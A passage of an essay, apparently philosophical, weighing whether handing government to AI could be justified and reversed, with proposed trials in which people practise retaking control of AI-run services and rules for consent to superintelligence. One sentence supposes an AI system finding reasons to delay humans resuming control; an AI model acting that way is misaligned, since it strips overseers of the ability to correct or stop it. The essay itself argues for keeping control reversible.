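Both sides could list their objections to the other's option and cross out any that also applied to their own. They would then ask whether anyone could answer the remaining objections without giving up the option being criticized. People might answer the objection that humans are cruel to animals by changing the law, which would leave humans in control. If the only way to answer the engineer were to make the handover revocable, a permanent handover would be harder to defend than continued human control. If human government also had serious faults that no reform could correct, the two options would be closer to equal.

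Governments could test whether a handover can be reversed. A city might let an AI system run its water supply for a year while a team of people kept practising how to run it. The team would take over without warning the system or using its help. Other cities would repeat the test with longer terms and more important services. If people always regained control quickly, a majority would have a better case for authorising limited terms of AI rule. If the teams lost their skills, or the system found reasons to delay them, nobody should believe a promise that a larger handover would be temporary. Even if every test succeeded, that wouldn't prove people could regain control from a system that ran everything, including the tests.

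Supporters of the two-part condition could specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, which populations must vote, and how often the vote must be repeated. If both sides accepted those rules before knowing the result, they would have a fair way to decide whether to build superintelligence. To authorise a permanent handover the same way, they would also have to explain what someone could do if she later changed her mind.
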